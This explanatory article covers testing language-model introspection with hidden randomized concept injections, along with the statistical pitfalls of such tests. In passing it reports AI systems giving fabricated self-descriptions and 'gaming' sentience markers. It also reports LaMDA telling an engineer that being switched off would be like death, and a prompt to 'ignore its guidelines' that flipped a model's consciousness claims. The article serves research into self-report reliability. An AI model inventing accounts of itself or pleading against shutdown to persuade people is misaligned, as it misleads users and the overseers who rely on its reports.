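# Randomized internal interventions as a defense against training-data contamination in introspection tests

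## Why a model's descriptions of itself are weak evidence

A large language model's description of its internal states is weak evidence of introspection, roughly the capacity to learn about one's own states from the inside. Even a convincing description may be the result of training-data contamination, in which the model's training text contains the answers or examples of how a passing subject talks. Randomized internal interventions guard against this when testing whether a model can observe its own internal states. The experimenter makes a randomly chosen change inside the model and, without revealing it, asks the model what changed.

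Perez and Long (2023) point out in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* that consciousness scientists surveyed by Francken and colleagues in 2022 put more confidence in people's subjective reports than in behavioural or neural measures. People often misjudge their own states, but when someone says "I am in pain", pain has usually helped cause the words, whereas a language model can produce the same words through a different process.

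### How a model produces a sentence about itself

Suppose someone types "What are you thinking about?" into a chatbot. Software splits the question into tokens, which are word-sized pieces of text, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. At every token position, each layer reads the vector there, computes something from it and from the vectors at earlier positions, and adds the result to the vector at that position. This running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, say "I", appends it to the text, and repeats the procedure until the reply reads "I am thinking about the sea."

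A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, and they differ from one input to the next. Its weights are the stored parameters that determine what each layer does with the numbers it receives. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same for every input.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model, given "What are you thinking about?", may well continue with another question or with the next line of a novel. Post-training turns it into an assistant. This phase usually starts with fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of chosen dialogues in which an assistant answers well. Developers then adjust the model towards the answers that human raters prefer. Šekrst (2026) stresses in *Who Put the I in AI?* that nobody in this process checks the model's internal states.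 An answer such as "I am thinking about the sea" therefore only has to be a good reply, whether or not it matches those states.

Šekrst also traced where such replies come from, using two families of small open models whose developers published their intermediate versions. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, the text used to pretrain the older family. It occurs about 0.28 times per billion tokens in a corpus close to the one used to pretrain the newer family, OLMo 2, and roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion in the dialogues OLMo 2's developers chose for fine-tuning. The finished OLMo 2 assistant denied being conscious in 23 of 25 samples, but in only 15 when told to answer in one word without hedging. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human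 day in 24 of 25, with riverside walks, birdsong and jogging.

That model is tiny, with about a billion parameters, and Šekrst does not claim that the numbers carry over to commercial systems. But commercial systems are also sensitive to framing. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg and colleagues (2025) got GPT, Claude and Gemini models to give opposite accounts of themselves under different prompts. Gemini 2.0 Flash described "a faint hum of cognitive activity" under one prompt and denied having any subjective experience under another. Šekrst concludes that if training undermines the affirmations as evidence, it undermines the denials too, a point sceptics tend to skip.

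The problem also affects topics other than consciousness. Scientific American reported that when Claude was asked how it had solved an equation, it gave a textbook explanation that did not match its inner workings.

### The gaming problem

In the Aeon essay *What Has Feelings?* (2023), Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch approach this difficulty from research on animal minds. Scientists who study pain in octopuses or crabs look for markers, such as nursing a wound, giving up something valuable to escape a noxious stimulus, or avoiding the place where the stimulus occurred. Each marker raises the probability of pain because pain is a good explanation for it.

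The inference fails for language models because of what Andrews and Birch call gaming, in which a non-sentient system uses human-generated training data to mimic behaviour likely to persuade people that it is sentient. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. In 2022 LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, told the engineer Blake Lemoine that being turned off "would be exactly like death for me". Its training data contained a lot of information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable, so this plea was to be expected from a system built to continue text as a human might. Persistent claims of this kind would not be stronger evidence. Andrews and Birch imagine a model that responds to a request for soldering-iron advertisements by complaining that it feels anxious and wants to be recognised as a person, but they note that their own essay, including this complaint, will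 soon enter the training data. The markers remain useful in animals such as octopuses because these animals can't learn them from human writing.

The definition covers only non-sentient systems, so calling a report gamed assumes that the system isn't sentient. The argument doesn't need that restriction. A report favours a hypothesis to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and training on human text makes "I am afraid" fairly probable either way. The report would therefore be weak evidence even if the model really was afraid. Birch returned to the problem in the 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience*, which recommends looking below surface behaviour for deep computational markers. The essay had suggested a similar approach, but cautioned that researchers can't yet use current theories of consciousness to decide which features to look for, because those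 theories were built to fit evidence from humans.

Introspection raises the same problem on a smaller scale, whether or not models are sentient. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, remarks that training data full of people introspecting gives models "a playbook for acting like introspective agents", whether or not they are such agents. Training text can supply the answer to a test question or the manner of a subject who passes, and a model can show one without the other. A model that describes itself as a transformer (the standard design for language models) is right, but may be right only because training taught it the sentence. When Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini for a poem about elephants and an account of its creative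 process, the account read like a person's but was most likely fabricated. It described brainstorming, mental pictures and revision, and included the claim to have "read the poem aloud several times", which Gemini had no means of doing.

If a test is scored on how convincing a model's self-descriptions are, the model can do well just by sounding convincing. This doesn't help when the test has a definite right answer that appears in no text, at least if there are many possible answers. Yes-or-no questions are less safe, because a model that has learned to say "yes, I notice something" will be right whenever the answer is yes.

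### Filtering the text, or training on checkable questions

One response is to keep human accounts of consciousness away from the system being tested. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed such an AI Consciousness Test in *Is Anyone Home?*, published in Scientific American in 2017. The tester "boxes in" the system by denying it the internet and any information about conscious experience or neuroscience, then asks it increasingly difficult questions. These test whether it conceives of itself as anything beyond its physical self, and whether it can handle stories about minds switching bodies or discuss why consciousness is hard to explain. At the top level, the tester checks whether it invents such ideas unaided. Schneider and Turner treat a pass as sufficient evidence of consciousness and a failure as inconclusive, since an infant would fail too.

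It is hard to decide how much a machine should know before its answers are used to test it for consciousness. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, consider one of Schneider's sample questions, which asks whether the system could survive the permanent deletion of its program. To understand the question, the system needs the concept of survival and presumably its opposite, and to respond as a conscious being might, it needs words for something like fear. The tester therefore has to find a system that can discuss a film in which people swap jobs but, unless it is conscious, struggles to discuss one in which they swap bodies. Udell and Schwitzgebel add that anyone who worries that a machine could behave convincingly with the wrong internal structure should still worry after it passes, because a mechanical explanation of the pass may still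 compete with consciousness.

For language models, the filtering is a serious obstacle. Perez and Long consider removing every training document with words such as "feel" or "perceive", but concede that the resulting model might struggle to talk coherently about experience. It would also be a worse model, because so much human writing involves desires and emotions. They suggest an easier variant in which developers tag each training text as distorting or harmless for self-reports, then ask their questions under the harmless tag. But the same weights learn from both kinds of text, so the distorting texts probably still influence the answers. A proposal on the forum LessWrong, *Pretraining an LLM without mentions of consciousness*, estimates that the computing for a meaningful experiment would cost roughly $3 million to $30 million. A commenter already training smaller filtered models reported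 spending about a month on making the filters robust. Another objected that a diligently filtered model won't understand the questions, while a loosely filtered one will only reveal what the filter let through. That objection seems right for questions about experience, and nobody has found a level of filtering that avoids both problems.

Perez and Long's main proposal leaves most of the text in the training data and adds training on questions about the model whose answers researchers can check. For example, the model might be asked whether it knows the answer to a question, whether it generated a passage, or which part of the input most influenced its reply. The developer then tests the model on whole categories of question withheld from training. If the model does well, it may have learned to apply concepts to itself in general, and Perez and Long hope this ability extends to questions nobody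 can check, such as whether it feels pain.

Several things can go wrong with a model's self-reports, and Perez and Long list most of them. The model may know its own abilities from documents about similar models. It may infer things about itself from its own output, as any reader could. It may fall back on habits from pretraining and human ratings when the questions are unfamiliar, and training for introspection might create the very states that researchers hoped to detect. Comșa and Shanahan worry that even success could leave researchers with a "mysterious" introspective faculty and no account of what connects the states to the reports. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) recounts later studies that trained models to report on internal states with some success. But researchers can still only hope that success on checkable questions carries over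 to uncheckable ones. Randomized interventions also provide checkable answers, but they don't rely on old facts about the model, because the experimenter creates a new fact for each trial.

### What would count as introspection

Whether a model passes also depends on what the test is meant to detect, and researchers disagree about that. Under what Comșa and Shanahan call a lightweight definition, a model introspects when it correctly reports its own state or workings, and that same state or those workings helped to cause the report. The model's report about the elephant poem fails, because imitation of human writers explains it better than any link to the model's workings. Their example of a pass involves sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. They asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was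 high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote of "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains and answered "high". This counts as a pass because the temperature shaped the sentence, which led to the correct report.

Song, Lederman and colleagues argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) that a correct self-report is not always introspection, even when the state it describes caused it. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can now correctly report a fever, and the causal chain behind the report starts in their own body, but they have not introspected. Their report does not rely on privileged access, which is a way of learning about one's own states that outsiders lack. *In-Context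 Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the everyday example of hunger, which people can recognise in themselves without watching their own behaviour. Song and colleagues count a process as introspection only if it yields information about internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge. They need the limit on computation because a researcher with unlimited access to the activations could in principle work out anything the model could.

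They then ran the temperature task on four GPT and Gemini models, at settings from 0 to 2. Every model nearly always answered "high" after being asked to write a crazy sentence and "low" after being asked to write a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second study, models judging their own temperature did no better than other models that saw only the prompt and the sentence. Neither group beat chance, so the task is poorly suited to detecting any advantage a model has in judging itself. The original example therefore often fails the lightweight definition's accuracy requirement, whether or not it was reliable in older versions of Gemini.

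Lindsey sets four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the description is true. A model that claims knowledge it lacks fails here.
- **Grounding:** the description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. "I am a transformer-based language model" fails if the model merely learned to say so.
- **Internality:** the influence does not run through the model's own earlier output. A model that notices its obsession with a topic by rereading its last few sentences fails.
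- **Metacognitive representation:** the model registers the fact about its state internally, before or while reporting it.

The earlier question illustrates the last criterion, which is the hardest to grasp. Someone asks a model what it is thinking about while an experimenter stimulates neurons that push it towards the word "love". The model begins with "I am thinking about", as replies to that question do, and the stimulation then makes it say "love". The report is correct and the state caused it, but the model may not have recognised the state before producing the word.

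Judgments of the same reports depend on which definition is used. The researchers made some of the judgments below, and the rest follow from the wording of the definitions.

| Report | Comșa and Shanahan | Song and colleagues | Lindsey |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I read the poem aloud several times" | Fails, since it is false | Fails, since it carries no information about the model | Fails accuracy |
| "I am a transformer-based language model", learned in training | Fails, for want of a causal link | Fails, since outsiders can know it as cheaply | Fails grounding |
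| "My temperature is high", judged from the model's own sentence | Passes if correct | Fails, since another reader can judge as well | Fails internality |
| "I am thinking about love", with the word pushed from inside | Passes on the letter | Depends on what an outside measurement would cost | Fails metacognitive representation |

Lindsey tests grounding by concept injection, which means adding the activation pattern for a concept to a running model and checking whether its reports change to match. Lindsey acknowledges having only indirect evidence for metacognitive representation, which comes from asking the model whether it notices any unexpected thought. Injecting the concept "love" does not by itself make the model say "yes", so Lindsey argues that to answer correctly, the model must in some way have registered that the thought was there.

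In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that correctly reporting an intervention is enough to show introspection. They require both privileged access and second-order computation, meaning that the report comes from a representation of the model's other representations. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of the activations crosses a threshold could detect interventions reliably, through a direct causal path and without reading any output, yet it would not be monitoring the state as such. They conclude that accuracy alone cannot distinguish such a rule from genuine self-monitoring. Researchers will therefore need cases where the two would give different answers, and eventually evidence about the model's mechanism.

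## Why text cannot supply the answer to a hidden random draw

A randomized intervention can rule out text as the source of a model's correct answer, though it can't settle how the model arrived at it. Suppose an experimenter uses concept injection with a list of 50 words. On each trial, software picks a word at random and injects its activation pattern while the model reads a question about injected thoughts. The prompt doesn't mention the word. The choice of word is a hidden draw, which means that it is random, happens after training, stays hidden from the model and determines the correct answer. Even if the model has read thousands of accounts of introspection, along with the experiment's code and word list, it can't learn from them whether this trial's word is "dust" or "poetry".

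### The argument in steps

Call the draw Z, the training text D, the prompt X and the model's report R.

1. Z is independent of D and X taken together, because the experimenter draws it at random after training and keeps it out of the prompt. In symbols, I(Z; D, X) = 0. Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero exactly when the two are independent.
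2. If a report comes from text alone, then D and X determine it, apart from random numbers that have nothing to do with Z, such as those the software uses to pick tokens.
3. Computation can't create information about Z that its inputs lack. This is the data processing inequality, which here gives I(Z; R) ≤ I(Z; D, X).
4. A report that comes from text alone therefore carries no information about Z, and matches it only as often as chance allows.
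5. So if reports match Z more often than chance allows, they don't come from text alone. Only the intervention varied with Z, so the information must have come through the intervention.

The inequality is easy to verify in this case. For any report r and any draw z, averaging over the possible texts d and prompts x gives

P(R = r | Z = z) = Σ P(R = r | d, x) · P(d, x | z) = Σ P(R = r | d, x) · P(d, x) = P(R = r).

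If a model's report comes from text alone, and the experimenter's random choice of what to inject is independent of that text, then the model is exactly as likely to say "dust" when the experimenter injected "poetry" as when the experimenter injected "dust".

The training text and the prompt have to be taken together. Suppose a laboratory published a balanced answer sheet before training began, then ran the trials in random order and included the trial number in each prompt. Neither the sheet nor the number alone would help a model guess the answer, but a model with both could look it up.

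Researchers can check for leaks of this sort by putting the same questions to an unaltered copy of the model, which has the same training text and sees the same prompt. Singh and colleagues describe one such check, by Plunkett and colleagues, who gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini extra training to make choices according to randomly drawn priorities, such as how much each feature of a flat should count. The unaltered models' guesses at these priorities were almost uncorrelated with the priorities the altered models used (r = 0.10 and −0.01). Because the extra training was itself the intervention, the draw only had to come after the earlier training.

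### What guessing scores

Suppose the experimenter draws from K concepts with equal probability, and a model that can only guess names concept k on a share q(k) of trials. The guess and the draw coincide with probability

Σ q(k) · (1/K) = (1/K) · Σ q(k) ≤ 1/K,

because the shares add up to at most 1. No guessing habit does better. When one of Lindsey's Claude variants wrongly claimed to notice an injected thought, the words it named most often were "apple" and "elephant". If "apple" is on a list of 50, a model that always answers "apple" scores 1 in 50 on average, and so does a model that picks a different listed word every time. A model that hasn't seen the list will waste some guesses on words outside it and score less.

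The proof assumes that each answer counts as correct for only one concept, but a lenient grader can break this assumption. If "something to do with nature" passed for ten of the 50 concepts, a model could score 20% by giving that answer every time. Lindsey avoided this problem in a second experiment. The grader, a language model, was given the injected word and nine random words and asked which one the answer resembled most. It picks only one word even when the answer is vague, so chance is 10%.

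Suppose a model answers yes to a detection question on a fixed share of trials, whatever happens inside it. Its hit rate (the share of intervention trials on which it answers yes) and its false alarm rate (the share of control trials on which it answers yes) will both equal that share on average. This holds whether the model always answers yes, never does, or does so on every third trial. The percentage of correct answers is less informative than comparing these two rates, because a model that always answers yes is 90% correct if nine trials in ten contain an intervention.

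*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) compares hit rates with false alarm rates in two standard ways. The first is d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate, and Φ⁻¹ converts each rate into a position on a bell curve. The second, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen intervention trial gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen control trial, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives a d′ of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. In Ferrara's largest set of trials, 11,216 matched pairs from two open models, the AUROC was about 0.5007. A copy of one of these models, trained to report such interventions, answered correctly on all 100 intervention trials and all 100 control trials, for a d′ of 5.15. This is the highest d′ possible with 100 trials of each kind under a common correction that replaces rates of 1 and 0 with 0.995 and 0.005. Without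 the correction, d′ would be infinite.

Lindsey scored each model by subtracting its false alarm rate from its rate of correct identifications. A model that guesses scores below zero. If it answers yes on a share y of trials, its false alarm rate is y, but with 50 concepts it names the right one on at most y/50 of the injected trials.

A success rate that looks poor can still be far above chance. If a model names the right concept on 20 of 100 trials, it fails four times in five, but with 50 equally likely concepts a guesser should get about 2 right. The probability of a guesser getting 20 or more is

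Σ C(100, j) · 0.02^j · 0.98^(100 − j), for j from 20 to 100, ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴,

or about 1 in 80 trillion. Almost all of this comes from the first term, because each later term is less than a tenth of the one before. The example resembles Lindsey's main result, in which Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with 50 randomly selected words, at the best layer and injection strength. A rate like that makes the model an unreliable witness, but it is very strong evidence that the answers depend on the injection.

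### How an experiment can go wrong

That calculation assumes that each concept is equally likely to be drawn. If the software chose "apple" on 30% of trials, a model that always said "apple" would score 30%. In general, the best expected score from guessing equals the probability of the most common concept, so the test should use that probability as its baseline.

The same applies when a test asks where a change occurred. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's activations on one of nine numbered sentences and asked which one, so chance was 1 in 9. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, injected a concept at one of ten labelled positions, or nowhere, and asked for the label or "none". Models may pick some positions or labels more often than others. If the draw is uniform,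 this does not change the average accuracy of guessing, but in a small test a favoured position may happen to be drawn too often. Zou and colleagues therefore screened their prompts for such preferences and repeated the test with the labels shuffled. With digits as labels, shuffling cut Gemma 3 12B's accuracy from 84% to 62% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 72% to 36%. Both remained well above the 10% expected from guessing among the positions.

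Wording in the prompt can also reveal the draw. Telling the model that half the trials contain an injection is safe, because the statement is the same on every trial. But a tester who asks "Are you sure?" only after wrong answers reveals the draw to a model that then changes its answer. Zou and colleagues kept the text identical in injected and untouched runs. To check whether the models were simply good at spotting the concept words, they also wrote those words into the prompt instead of injecting them, and the models located them poorly.

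A leak can also produce high scores when nothing has been injected. Rubin and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to identify the altered sentence. In one comparison with pretrained models, the probe's scores were unexpectedly high even without an injection. The information argument applies to classifiers as well as language models, so unless the result was a fluke, something other than an injection must have revealed the answer. Rubin and colleagues couldn't explain the result and drew no conclusions from that comparison.

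Researchers can also produce apparent success by choosing their settings after seeing the results. Concept injection requires a choice of layer and strength, and most studies try many combinations. A guesser with a 2% chance of success on each trial, tested on 50 trials at each of 50 settings, has about a 59% chance of getting four or more right at one or more settings. A researcher who reported only such a setting would report a success rate of at least 8%, four times the rate expected from guessing.

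Lucky guessing, even with a search for the best setting, can't explain Lindsey's 20%. If that figure means 10 words out of 50, a guesser would do as well at any one setting about once in 20 million attempts, so a search over a thousand settings would turn up such a result only about once in 20,000 searches. But because 20% is the best result from a search, it probably overstates how often the model would succeed on fresh trials at the same setting.

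The remedy is to choose the settings on one set of trials and measure performance on another. Singh and colleagues searched 50 combinations for Llama 3.1 70B, then reran the best one with more samples. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength on separate prompts, but they kept only the 300 concepts that the model had located best on those prompts, so their accuracy figures describe concepts unusually easy to locate. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge choosing their main setting after inspecting the full range of results.

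Strong injections often make a model incoherent, and discarding the incoherent replies creates a subtler problem. Suppose a model says yes to 20 of every 100 questions and no to the rest, regardless of what happens inside it. If the injection garbles half of the "no" replies and the researcher discards those, 20 of the remaining 60 replies are yes. The hit rate then appears to be 33%, against a false alarm rate of 20%, although the injection hasn't turned any no into a yes. The remaining replies carry information about the draw only because the injection affected which replies were discarded.

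Lindsey counted incoherent replies as failures, which is the cautious choice. This choice can change the result. Ferrara got a pooled d′ of +0.0039 after leaving out every pair with an unreadable reply, but −0.1217 after keeping those pairs and counting unreadable replies as no sign of detection. The shift is about 32 times the original estimate and reverses its sign, so Ferrara doesn't treat the small positive figure as evidence of detection.

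Finally, an experiment may have too few control trials. If the true false alarm rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n control trials is (1 − f)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper confidence limit on f, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If there are no false alarms in 30 trials, the limit is about 10%, and if there are none in 100, it is about 3%. Lindsey ran 100 control trials on each production Claude model and saw no false alarms, so the true rate for any one of them is probably below 3%, well short of Opus 4.1's 20% success rate.

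In Zou and colleagues' experiments, Gemma answered "none" on every untouched trial when the labels were letters in order, but this result appears to rest on only 30 prompts. With shuffled digits, Llama wrongly named a position on 87% of untouched trials. Its 36% accuracy at locating injections was far above chance, so its answers carried information about where an injection was, but its claim that there had been an injection was very weak evidence of one.

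### Labels that are internal but not random

A fact about a model's activations can also be a fact about the text it is reading. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) borrowed the idea of neurofeedback, in which people learn to regulate their brain activity by watching a live readout of it. They used 1,200 short first-person descriptions of morally acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. For each sentence used in the test, they averaged the model's activations at a given layer and measured how far the average lay along a chosen direction. They labelled the sentence 1 if the result was above the median and 0 if it was below.

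The model then saw a series of labelled sentences and had to predict the label of a new one. The prompt described each label as a score for "the activation of your brain when speaking each sentence". Some directions came from logistic regression, which here finds the direction that best separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. Others came from principal component analysis, which finds the directions where the activations vary most, regardless of meaning.

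Llama 3.1 8B became more accurate as it saw more examples. It did best on the moral direction, and it did better on components that explained more of the variation. A classifier with full access to the activations was much more accurate than the model. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor some of their activations, within a "metacognitive space" much smaller than the full range of directions.

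These labels come from inside the model, but they involve no hidden draw. Once the weights and the rest of the prompt are fixed, the sentence determines the activations, which determine the label, so the prompt carries information about the answer. Someone who had never seen an activation could notice that most sentences labelled 1 describe kind acts and label the next one accordingly. Lindsey had already suggested that the models might be picking up on the meaning of the examples.

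To test this possibility for the principal components, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the vectors that represent a sentence's words before any layer has processed them. The classifier therefore had no access to the model's later computations, yet with comparable numbers of examples it matched or beat the model's own predictions. The model's accuracy is therefore not evidence of privileged access and does not meet Song and colleagues' standard for introspection.

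For the moral direction, they randomly shuffled the moral labels before running the regression. The resulting direction has no particular meaning, but it still gives every sentence a definite label based on the activations. A system that could read its own activations along that direction could in principle get every label right. But the model's accuracy fell almost to the score it would get by always giving the more common label. Llama 3.1 70B and a Qwen 2.5 model gave similar results.

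The shuffling result has another possible explanation. Ji-An and colleagues hold that models can monitor only some directions, and a meaningless one may not be among them. But this doesn't strengthen the original evidence, because the words of the sentence may be enough for the directions on which the models did well. Singh and colleagues don't claim that every test of this type must fail. Ji-An and colleagues point out that such tests have an advantage over injection because they leave the activations in their natural range, whereas an outside intervention can push a model into states it would never otherwise enter.

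Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to control their activations by imitating one of the labels. A model that is free to write its own sentence can do this by writing something kind, and the effect was much smaller when the researchers supplied the sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* removed the remaining clues by having models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score, without telling them what the score measured, such as how positive their activations were. Across four models and three datasets, the effects were small and inconsistent. In one set of tests, the activations became more positive over the session even when the score rewarded negativity or was random. Learning control from a score alone may be much harder than reporting a state, so these results are weak evidence about whether models can introspect, but they do suggest that clues in the text accounted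 for much of the earlier success.

### Dependence without a known path

When the draw is hidden, above-chance accuracy shows that the reports depend causally on the intervention. Randomization serves the same purpose as in a drug trial, where patients are assigned to the drug at random so that nothing else differs systematically between the groups. The reports therefore meet Lindsey's grounding criterion. Singh and colleagues agree that concept injection meets their requirement of privileged access "by design", since nobody could work out the answer from the input.

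A chance-level score is harder to interpret. By the data processing inequality, a report can't carry more information about the draw than the model's activations do, but it can carry much less. Rubin and colleagues compared a probe of the activations with the model's own reports at different stages in the training of OLMo 3 32B. After 8.4 billion tokens, early in pretraining, the probe identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model scored 11.1%, which is chance. By the end of base training, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The model's score fell to 37.7% when they made the change at layer 6 instead of layer 0, so a failure at one layer doesn't show that a model is unable to report such changes.

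Even in an untrained model with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled answers. Rubin and colleagues conclude that locating an alteration may not require any general ability to inspect internal computation.

Information can appear in one part of a reply but not another. In Ferrara's tests, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same yes-or-no answer on every scorable trial, but its stated confidence tended to be lower after an intervention. The confidence ratings distinguished intervention trials from controls with an AUROC of 0.647.

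The information argument also doesn't show how the intervention affects the report. The model might infer the intervention from its own earlier output, which Lindsey's internality criterion doesn't allow. Zou and colleagues exclude this possibility by scoring the first token of the answer, before the model has any output to read. Ferrara instead shows the visible text to an unaltered copy of the model and requires the altered model to do better than the copy.

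Other paths stay inside the model and are harder to rule out. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a prompt contradicts something the model has learned, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict a label that reflected how strongly its activations encoded one of the two answers. Singh and colleagues found that classifiers given only the vectors for two of the names involved, such as "Paris" and "Rome", did at least as well as the model. But the original researchers had also injected an activation pattern for the false answer while leaving the text unchanged, and the model's predictions shifted. Singh and colleagues accept that the injection influenced the predictions, but argue that it could have simply disturbed something the model was computing from the two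 names. In that case, the predictions would have depended on the model's internal state without the model having monitored it.

Ferrara distinguishes first-order leakage, in which the altered activations push the model directly towards certain words, from second-order access, in which one part of the computation reads or summarises the state of another and the report is based on the result. Leakage can produce a correct report by a route that bypasses the state the report describes, which philosophers call causal bypassing. A correct detection also doesn't show whether the model registered a change inside itself or only that something was odd. In all of these cases the report carries information about the hidden draw, and the hit rates and false alarm rates can be identical.

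## Injecting a concept into a model's activations

Many tests that alter a model's activations follow the concept injection protocol from Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025). The injected activation pattern, called a steering vector, is a direction in activation space associated with a concept.

### Making a steering vector

To make the vector for "dust", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about dust." and recorded the residual stream at one layer, at the last token before the reply. By then the model has read the whole request and is about to talk about dust. But much of what the activations contain at that point would be the same for any word, for example that a request has just ended and an answer comes next. To remove this shared part, Lindsey recorded the activations for 100 other words, such as "jackets", "fog" and "courage",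 and subtracted their average:

v = a(dust) − average of a(w) over the 100 baseline words w.

The resulting vector roughly represents the difference between being about to discuss dust and being about to discuss something else. Lindsey made 50 of these vectors from a randomly selected list of words that also included "poetry", "secrecy", "xylophones" and "denim". Adding a vector strongly enough makes a model's replies drift towards its word, which is some evidence that the vector represents the intended concept. The vector may also carry other meanings, which Lindsey lists as a limitation of the study.

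Injecting the vector is a single addition:

h′ = h + αv.

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position, and α is the injection strength. The later layers compute from h′ instead of h. Suppose the residual stream held only three numbers. If the activations for "dust" were (2.0, 0.5, −1.0) and the average for other words was (1.2, 0.7, −1.4), then v would be (0.8, −0.2, 0.4). With α = 2, a residual stream of (0.3, 1.1, 0.6) would become (1.9, 0.7, 1.4).

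Strengths from different studies are hard to compare. Lindsey's α multiplies the difference without rescaling it, so a strength of 2 adds twice the gap between "dust" and the average word. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), a study of small open models, first rescales every vector to length 1, so a strength of 2 adds a vector of length 2 whatever the concept.

### A trial from start to finish

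Each conversation in Lindsey's experiment opens with the experimenter telling the model that he or she studies language models, can access its network's internals, and has found patterns of activity that correspond to concepts. The experimenter adds that he or she can inject these patterns, or "thoughts", and will do so on half of the trials. After a scripted "Ok." from the assistant, the experimenter announces the first trial and asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" The experimenter also asks what the thought is about if the model detects one.

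The injection starts at the blank line just before the trial is announced and continues at every position through the end of the model's reply. The model therefore processes the earlier explanation without the vector.

In one trial, Lindsey injected the concept "dust" into Claude Opus 4.1 at strength 2, about two-thirds of the way through its layers. The model replied that it noticed something unusual, a sense of "dust" that felt "artificially prominent", and concluded that it had detected an injected thought about dust. It also mentioned dryness and fine granular matter. Lindsey's method can verify that the model detected an injection and named the right concept, but not its description of how the thought felt, which the model may have made up.

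Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, report noticing an unusual or injected thought, and name the right concept or something close to it. It also had to report noticing the thought before naming the concept or at the same time. A reply in which the tested model denied having mental states counted as a failure.

The rule about order enforces Lindsey's internality criterion. Because the injection continues during the reply, it can make the model output an unrelated word, which the model can then read and flag as odd. This happened when Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a later layer. Opus 4.1 first said that it detected nothing and that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", then remarked that this was odd and changed its answer to yes. The final answer was correct, but anyone reading the reply could have noticed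 the same odd word.

The rule is less strict about replies that detect and name the thought in one sentence. Lindsey told the grader to accept "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" the injected word. A model might say this only because the vector was pushing it towards that word, so such a reply is weaker evidence of metacognitive representation than one that first reports an unusual thought.

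### How often the model succeeded

Lindsey ran 50 trials with randomly drawn concepts for each combination of model, layer and strength (1, 2, 4 or 8). Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at their best settings, and none of the nine production models produced a false positive in 100 control trials.

For Opus 4.1, success peaked sharply at one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Lindsey took each vector from the layer it was injected into, so the study can't show whether success was lower at other layers because they represent the concept poorly or because the model makes less use of an injection there. Injecting at later layers sometimes made the model mention the concept without recognising that anything had been injected.

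The range of useful strengths was also narrow, with strengths 2 and 4 working best. With weaker injections, the model usually said it detected nothing. Stronger ones caused what Lindsey calls "brain damage", in which the concept takes over the reply. After a strong injection of "dust", the model described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one, and after "vegetables" it said that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". At even higher strengths, the text was often garbled.

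Injection strength alone doesn't explain some failures. After an injection of "ocean", the model reported detecting no injected thought, then added that the ocean remained calm. The concept had clearly influenced the reply, but the model had either not detected it or not reported it. Some concepts also went undetected at strengths that were high enough for others to be detected. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", although it had some success with famous people, countries, concrete nouns and verbs.

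Lindsey also injected vectors with no known meaning. Opus 4.1 noticed random vectors on 9 of 100 trials, but only when they were as large as a concept vector at strength 8. It detected reversed concept vectors, −v, about as often as ordinary ones at strength 4. The model claimed to notice words such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", with no discernible pattern. These trials can only test detection, because no word would be a correct answer. But they suggest that a model can detect an injection and then make up its content. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* reports that large open models often detect an injection without being able to identify it.

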